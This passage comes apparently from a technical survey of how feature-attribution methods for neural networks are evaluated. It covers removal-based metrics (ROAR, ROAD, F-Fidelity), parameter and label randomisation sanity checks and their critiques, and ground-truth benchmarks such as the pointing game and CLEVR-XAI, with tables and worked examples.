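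Lower accuracy is better because it means the attribution highlighted pixels whose information the new network could not get elsewhere. The network was trained throughout on images with mean-coloured gaps, so the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, when the informative ones began to be removed.

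They then applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). Their controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which highlights edges without using the model. The table gives results for ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed.

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| Random | 63.5% |
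| Sobel filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |

Three well-known methods did worse than random at this level on all three data sets. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, both variants of SmoothGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The three methods did poorly partly because they give some pixels strongly negative scores, and a ranking from highest to lowest removes these pixels last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the same methods did slightly better than random. The results also depend on how many pixels are removed. With 10% removed, Guided Backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking on all three data sets even without squaring.

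ROAR takes a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Half of the data sets kept the top pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods on CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet because of the computation required.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the attribution explains. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the original model uses only the first, so the correct attribution is (1, 0). When the evaluator removes the first feature, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy does not fall. ROAR therefore scores the correct attribution no better than (0, 1). It measures how much information about the label the data loses when the selected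 features are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundancy, but argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

A ROAR score is also an average over a whole data set, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular prediction is right. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) makes this point about two financial data sets, where the ROAR scores of five methods differed by at most 0.010.

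### ROAD: hiding the shape of the gap

ROAR gives an attribution a poor score if accuracy does not fall after retraining, so it can penalize a good attribution when the position of the removed pixels reveals the class. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the evaluator removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can then classify every image correctly from the position of the gap, so its accuracy does not fall.

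Rong and colleagues found that masks leak severe amounts of class information on real images. They trained a network only on the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method selected. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the gaps are filled. Then:

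I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class, and it largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal.

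In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the mask contributes 1 bit because it completely reveals the class, and the remaining pixels add nothing. If the gap is plainly visible, the last term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the replacement hides the gap completely, the last term is 1 and the total is correctly 0.

The leak raises accuracy, which worsens an attribution's score when the most relevant features are removed first (MoRF) and improves it when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). Rong and colleagues compared four variants of Integrated Gradients using retraining and mean replacement, and the version with SmoothGrad was the worst in MoRF and the best in LeRF.

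Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the gap harder to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

x(i, j) = ⅙ × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise recognise a filled pixel by the exact formula. This procedure is called noisy linear imputation. Rong and colleagues trained another network to detect which pixels were filled in. It made almost no errors when pixels were filled with the mean colour and many more when they were filled by noisy linear imputation.

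They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different conditions and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

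ROAD omits retraining because it barely changed the rankings once the gaps left by removed features were hard to see. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

ROAD also has the advantage of testing the original network, but its images are still somewhat unfamiliar to that network. With half of the pixels replaced in the earlier example, the original network was right 45.6% of the time and a retrained one 67.5%. The gain in consistency was also smaller on Food-101. Without retraining, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF was −0.03 with noisy linear imputation and 0.32 with mean colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together on this data set, so small differences could change the ranking. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD was no more consistent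 than simple baselines on a wider range of models and data.

A metric can be consistent and still be biased. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two rankings that ignored the model. Removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Because ROAR scores a ranking higher when accuracy falls further, it favors rankings that remove compact shapes.

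Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods. The blurring filter has no access to the model, so it can't add information about it, but blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with Grad-CAM on ROAR. This bias may explain part of the large lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels.

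### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random gaps

ROAR's leak arises because the new network trains on gaps that the attribution chose. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by using random gaps, which contain no information about the class. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy, which means training it further, on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features removed at random. The default is 10%.
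2. Take the s top-scored features of a test input and remove a random half of them, but never more than a fraction β of the whole input.
3. Record whether the copy still gives the right class, repeat this 50 times with different random choices, and average the loss of accuracy over the test set. A larger loss is better.

The limit in the second step keeps the test inputs similar to those the copy saw during fine-tuning. In an image of 1,000 pixels, the evaluator can remove at most 100. To test the attribution's top 100 pixels, the evaluator removes half of them, or 50. Half of the top 500 would be 250, which exceeds the limit, so the evaluator removes 100. For a companion score, the evaluator removes features from outside the top s in the same way, and a smaller loss is better.

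On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, setting a random 10% of pixels to zero cut the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.1% on intact images and 73.0% on damaged ones. The same copy can also be used to evaluate every attribution method. Evaluating two methods took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, and the time saved grows with each additional method.

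To test whether the metric ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the output of an established method, which gave them six versions with a known order from best to worst. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order when they removed the top-scored features. A value of 1 means perfect recovery and −1 means exactly the reverse order (the original paper uses the opposite sign). "Partial removal" takes out random portions of the top features, as F-Fidelity does, but without fine-tuning.

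| Explanation and data set | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. In two of them, partial removal did equally well, so fine-tuning made no difference. Fine-tuning did help with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, a related method, on CIFAR-100, but recovery of the order was still far from perfect. Plain removal and ROAR put those explanations in nearly the reverse order, rating the noisiest best. Plain removal probably failed because noise breaks up the compact regions these methods highlight, and scattered holes disturb the original network more. When the metrics kept the top-scored features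 and removed others, all four recovered the order perfectly in these experiments.

The known order holds only if the starting explanation is good, since adding noise to a useless one would not make it worse. Telling an explanation from a noisy copy of itself may also be easier than ranking two different methods.

F-Fidelity measures how much the selected features matter to the fine-tuned copy, which may differ from the original model. Zheng and colleagues found that raising β made the copy more resistant to missing pixels but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions. Fine-tuning a vision transformer with the default β lowered its accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images from 50.3% to 46.9%. Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning highlighted similar regions, but Zheng and colleagues compared only a few examples by eye.

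They recommend first measuring how much random removal harms the original model. If the harm is small, the evaluator can use plain removal and test the original model directly. The harm was small for most of their text classifiers, one of which lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when they removed 10% of the words. For language models that are harmed more by missing words, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes including masked words when fine-tuning the model for its task, so that the evaluator tests the same model that is in use.

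## Randomising the model's weights: the MPRT

Unlike removal metrics, which change the input, the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) changes the model. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, computes the attribution again for the same input and measures how similar the two attributions are. A faithful attribution should change. The input stays complete, so the evaluator does not need a replacement value.

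*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test with a two-weight model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the gradient attribution. Suppose training gives the weights (4, 1), randomisation replaces them with (−1, 2), and the input is (10, 1). The table also includes Input×Gradient and an attribution that ignores the model and returns the input.

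| Attribution | Trained weights (4, 1) | Random weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Input×Gradient | (40, 1) | (−10, 2) |
| Input only | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |

The gradient passes, because the ranking of the two features reverses whether or not the signs count. The input-only attribution fails. Input×Gradient passes only if the signs count, since −10 is lower than 2 and the ranking reverses. If the signs are ignored, feature 1 ranks first both times, because its input value of 10 is large enough to offset the change in the weights. The same ambiguity appears in real networks.

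### Running the test

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution for one class and one input with the trained model.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random values.
3. Compute the attribution for the same class and input again.
4. Measure the similarity of the two attributions, and average over many inputs.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts with the output layer and randomises one more layer at each stage until no trained weights remain. Independent randomisation randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to find out which layers the attribution depends on. Many later studies use only full randomisation, the last stage of the cascade.

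They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, once with signs and once on absolute values. They also correlated histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map, and used the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the values. The first factor compares average brightness and the second compares the pattern. Identical maps score 1. On all these measures, lower similarity after randomisation is supposed to be better.

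### Which methods passed and failed

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, along with smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods showed no change, no matter how many layers were randomised.

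Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation stayed fairly high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM's pass is also ambiguous, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 are among the highest, close to those of Guided Backpropagation.

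The outline survives in Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the shape of the digit or bird. Convolution can have a similar effect even when the method doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a plain area but changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even though the network has learned nothing. They also found that Guided Backpropagation's maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

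Methods that remove features and use only the model's outputs have also passed. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that the Shapley or occlusion scores of two models f and f′ with d features can differ by only a limited amount:

‖a(f, x) − a(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × max |f − f′|

The right side of the bound contains the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input. Models with identical outputs must therefore get identical attributions, but the bound does not guarantee that different models get different ones. Lin and colleagues tested this with cascading randomisation. On a wine quality data set, similarity fell faster for the removal-based methods than for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient.

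### Randomising the labels

A companion test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The evaluator compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If heatmaps of CT scans stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

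The results were similar to those of the weight test. The maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Those from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient changed mainly in their signs, and the digit was still easy to see. Label randomisation requires a second training run, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Its advantage is that it compares two trained networks, whereas the MPRT compares a trained network with one whose weights have been randomised.

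### Signs, tasks and unstable gradients

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes cascading randomisation if the evaluator keeps the signs of the attributions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the problem to multiplying by the input. They ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without that step. After randomisation, SSIM was almost half as high without the multiplication as with it. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised.

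The signed comparison is a fairer test of the scores because it uses all the information in them. The unsigned comparison is still relevant when people look at heatmaps that show only magnitudes, since they would see much the same bird whether or not the network had been trained.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that randomisation can make an attribution method less accurate. For Integrated Gradients, the average infidelity, which is a squared error, rose from 2.8 in the trained network to more than 12 million when the random layers reached the middle of the network. They think random weights made the network's output less smooth, so adding up gradients along a path became a poor approximation. A map may therefore change partly because the method works badly on the random network, and this change improves the method's MPRT score.

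The task can also determine the MPRT's result. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network uses it and a random network may respond to it too. Their maps may then agree even if the attribution method explains both networks correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) treats the task as a confounder because it affects both what the trained model learns and which images the evaluator uses to compare the maps.

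They designed tasks where a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one task, the network classified digits by whether their bottom half was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a certain group of categories. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test that it had failed on standard data.

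Yona and Greenfeld judged these results by eye from example maps. Guided Backpropagation still fails the test on ordinary photographs, but the results refute the general claim that it is independent of the model. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the MPRT may be too weak to choose between plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation if both pass on suitable tasks.

### Why noise gets the best score

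Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two kinds of metric. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the MPRT but clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test. Most of these authors also developed LRP, and they acknowledge that their occlusion test has weaknesses. But their explanation of the conflict does not depend on that test being right.

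They proved a theorem about SSIM. Suppose the means of two patches are fixed and their covariance is not negative. Then the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, where it is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second factor, so reducing it lowers SSIM. For two patches with equal means, variances of 1 and C₂ = 0.01, SSIM is 1.21/2.01, or 0.60, if the maps share some structure and have a covariance of 0.6. If the maps are unrelated noise with a covariance of 0, SSIM is 0.01/2.01, or 0.005. An "attribution" that draws new random numbers each time, without using the model, therefore gets an almost perfect MPRT score. Other similarity measures, including rank correlation, have the same weakness.

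This affects real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply between nearby inputs that they resemble noise. Plain gradients and Input×Gradient inherit this noise, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Their low similarity after randomisation may come from sensitivity to the weights, noise, or both, and the MPRT can't separate the two.

### What survives top-down randomisation

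Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful attribution should often stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful method should score that pixel at about zero before and after randomisation.

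They illustrated this with VGG-16, an image classifier, by randomising every layer above the twelfth. With five different sets of random weights, LRP's maps still highlighted the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, and gave little relevance to the surface of a lake and to grass. The lower layers had already responded weakly to those plain areas.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues considered a single unit whose incoming weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and where one group of inputs is at least K times as active as another. They proved that the probability of the weaker group matching a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most the probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds K. The variable's scale is the square root of the ratio of the groups' sizes. For two groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3%. The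 output of random upper layers will therefore usually come mostly from the regions that were already most active.

Skip connections preserve even more. These are links that copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When the layer's weights θ become random, the network behaves approximately like a sum of two parts:

f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Only A depends on the random weights. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, randomising one late layer left the scores of the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. LRP's map for the correct class barely changed, and the part of it that passed through the skip connection was nearly identical. A method whose map changed completely would have got a better MPRT score while misrepresenting a network whose behaviour had changed little.

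Randomising one layer can leave a map nearly intact even in a model without skip connections. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) adapted RISE to explain why a model places two images close together or far apart. They tested it on VGG-16, which has no skip connections, with a photograph of a bee and one of a fly. Under cascading randomisation from the top, the rank correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.28. When they randomised each layer on its own, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. The individual values mean little because they come from only one pair of images, but the choice of procedure clearly matters.

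### Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes that do not rely on top-down randomisation. Smooth MPRT randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers no longer preserve the pattern, and Efficient MPRT scores only the fully random network.

Smooth MPRT also reduces noise before it compares the maps. It makes N copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the attributions:

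q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

Here eᵢ is the trained model's attribution for copy i, êᵢ is the partly random model's attribution for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A lower q is better. Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 copies and recommend N = 50, beyond which the results changed little.

Averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which worsened their scores, but barely changed the scores of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. The effect was small, though. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of the difference. Averaging also makes the methods less distinct, since SmoothGrad does the same averaging, and it means the evaluator no longer tests the maps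 that users would see.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and computes the relative increase after full randomisation:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the scores in bin i. If the trained model's scores fall equally into four bins, the entropy is 2.0, using base-2 logarithms. If randomisation spreads the scores over six bins with shares of ¼, ¼, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy rises to 2.5. The result is the relative increase, (2.5 − 2.0)/2.0 = +0.25. A higher result is better, on the assumption that a random network's explanation is more disordered than a trained network's.

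Efficient MPRT needs only two attributions per input. It also removes much of the advantage of noise, because a new set of random numbers has about the same histogram as the last one and so scores close to 0. But a histogram doesn't record which feature has which value. If randomisation changes an attribution from (4, 2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2, 4), the score is still 0 even though the ranking of the features has reversed.

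Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and a random attribution on four combinations of network and data. No method was best on all four, and none came near the maximum entropy after randomisation. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. The random attribution consistently did worse than under the original MPRT, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below it.

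They also scored the three tests for reliability, from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after minor changes to the input or the model and different results after disruptive ones. Over 16 comparisons, all three averaged well below a perfect 1, with 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original. One of the two repaired versions scored highest in every comparison, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

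Other researchers have started to use the new versions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT with a test called Random Logit, which measures the similarity between the maps for two different classes without changing the weights.

### One method, opposite verdicts

Papers from 2026 show how much the similarity measure still matters. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a network into two networks without negative weights, whose difference equals the original. They then ran versions of existing methods, including SplitLRP and SplitCAM, on the pair and randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. The table gives the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, so lower values mean that a method is more sensitive to the weights.

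| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |

Deconvolution and SplitLRP fail completely on Spearman's correlation because the order of the pixels is practically unchanged. On SSIM, both look more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients, probably because SSIM responds to changes in scale and contrast, which a rank correlation ignores. Zimmermann and Loho describe SplitCAM and a related gradient method as exceptionally sensitive to the learned weights. All their versions of these two methods beat every established method in the comparison on SSIM, but Input×Gradient beats every version on Spearman's correlation.

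*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar split for a small vision transformer that classifies medical images. The test used 28 images and randomised all the weights. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two attribution vectors, and the overlap is the share of the top 10% of patches that the two maps have in common. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Spearman | Top-10% overlap |
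|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and the gradient version also uses gradients. The maps from gradient attention rollout and RISE did not change at all according to cosine similarity, but changed almost completely according to the other two columns. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the vectors (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank their features in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999.

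*qZACH-ViT* calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures. The table does not support this, since Integrated Gradients has a higher overlap than three of the other four methods. Gradient attention rollout had the best deletion and insertion scores in the main comparison, but the paper interprets them cautiously because of the randomisation results.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. This measure has a different weakness, because if randomisation reversed the sign of every score, r would be −1 and the measured change would be 0.

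### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, which have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward layer, so randomising a single layer, or only the top few, leaves much of the original signal in place. Randomising all the weights, with several random draws, avoids most of this problem.

The evaluator also has to reduce the attribution to one score per word. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of hundreds of numbers, and a gradient method scores each number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores. The positive and negative scores partly cancelled, which removed most of the pattern that multiplying by the input leaves in image maps. Combining the scores another way, such as adding their absolute values, could give a different result.

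For a model that generates text, the evaluator must also decide which output to explain. A random model produces gibberish, so one option is to keep the trained model's response and explain the probability that the random model gives to the same words. The similarity measure must also suit text. SSIM does not, because it depends on neighbouring pixels, and rank correlations are unreliable for short inputs. With four words, a random ordering has a one-in-six chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more with the original.

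Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the test to BERT, an early transformer language model, after training it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They randomised it from the top down, with ten random draws per layer. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for Integrated Gradients both with and without multiplication by the input, so the version that had trouble with images passed easily on text. The median rank correlation was also near zero, but it varied more than it did for images. These results show that a verdict on images may not carry over to text, but they come from one small classifier and about ten sentences, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger text-generating models.

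The evidence on other transformers is also limited. *qZACH-ViT* used 28 medical images, and the study of scaling vision models used 32 photographs of pets and one random seed. Meijer and Bos explained distances in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but ran the MPRT only on VGG-16.

*GeoXplain* (2026) tested attributions for Aurora, a weather-forecasting transformer, on three cases with five random seeds. After full randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients, RISE and a third method became nearly constant, so these methods clearly depended on the learned weights and passed. But with fixed bins, a nearly constant map has an entropy close to zero, so Efficient MPRT would give them a score close to −1. A random network's explanation is not always more complex than a trained network's.

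### Rejecting methods without ranking them

A method can pass the MPRT and still be wrong. In the two-weight model, an attribution of (−w₁, −w₂) changes whenever the weights change, so it scores exactly as well as the gradient, even though it gives every effect the wrong sign. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Among methods that pass, a lower similarity may only mean more noise, and Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used to pass or fail methods, not to rank them.

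The original MPRT has no threshold for deciding whether a method passes. Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, and by that standard every method they tested passed, including Guided Backpropagation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a more informative comparison. It computes Integrated Gradients maps for a trained weather model and for several versions with random weights, then compares the random models' maps with each other as well as with the trained model's. The random models share the input and architecture but no learned weights, so the similarity of their maps shows how much agreement the input and architecture produce on their own. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other, so training had affected the attributions.

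This control also detects an attribution that is pure noise, because its maps for the trained model are at least as similar to the maps for randomised models as those maps are to each other. But it can be too strict, because gradients that depend on the weights may still be so noisy that their maps look equally unrelated in every comparison.

Failing the test is grounds for rejecting a method only if the randomisation changed the model's behaviour. The evaluator can check this by comparing the model's outputs before and after, as Binder and colleagues did for ResNet-34. The task must also be one where a trained and an untrained network should rely on different parts of the input. If both conditions hold and the signed scores, their ranking and the top features all stay the same, the method is not explaining what that model learned. This conclusion applies only to that model and task. Guided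 Backpropagation, for example, failed on ordinary photographs but passed on Yona and Greenfeld's pairs.

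## Checking attributions against known answers

A more direct way to grade an attribution is to compare it with a reference answer that lists the features the model used or how much each contributed. Since no such list exists for an ordinary trained network, researchers derive one from human labels, or build data sets and models in which they control what the network can use. More control makes the reference more reliable but the model less like the ones people want to explain.

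### Boxes around objects

Many public collections of photographs come with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. The simplest test that uses them is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The evaluator computes a heatmap for one category in the image, such as "dog", and finds the highest-scored pixel. If the pixel lies on a labelled dog, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The score is the share of hits:

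pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The heatmap does not have to cover the whole animal, because only one pixel counts. For text, the words that people mark as evidence can serve as the reference.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, raise two objections to the pointing game. First, always pointing to the centre of the image scores well, since photographers tend to put the object there. Second, the classifier may rely on the background, and a correct heatmap would then score badly. One classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies, and others have failed to recognise a cow on a beach or have reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Conversely, people may accept a heatmap that highlights the object even if the network used something else (*AttributionLab*, 2023).

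### Questions about plain scenes

Arras and colleagues built a data set, CLEVR-XAI, in which the background does not help a network answer questions about an image. It contains 10,000 computer-generated images of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and its attributions are compared with an exact mask of the pixels of the object the question asks about. The data set has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve several.

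They score a heatmap with non-negative values R in two ways:

relevance mass accuracy = (sum of R inside the mask) / (sum of R over the whole image)

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the top K pixels inside the mask) / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. Higher is better for both. Suppose a 4 × 4 heatmap has the values below, and the object covers the four bold pixels in the middle.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
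|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **6** | **4** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **5** | **1** | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The values inside the mask add up to 16 and all the values add up to 24, so the mass accuracy is 16/24, or 0.67. The four highest values are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and three of them are inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would have a mass accuracy of 4/16, or 0.25, which is the share of the image that the object covers. If the value in the bottom right corner rises from 1 to 17, the mass accuracy falls to 16/40, or 0.40, and the pointing game changes from a hit to a miss, but the rank accuracy stays at 0.75.

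The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table shows the average scores on those correct answers.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

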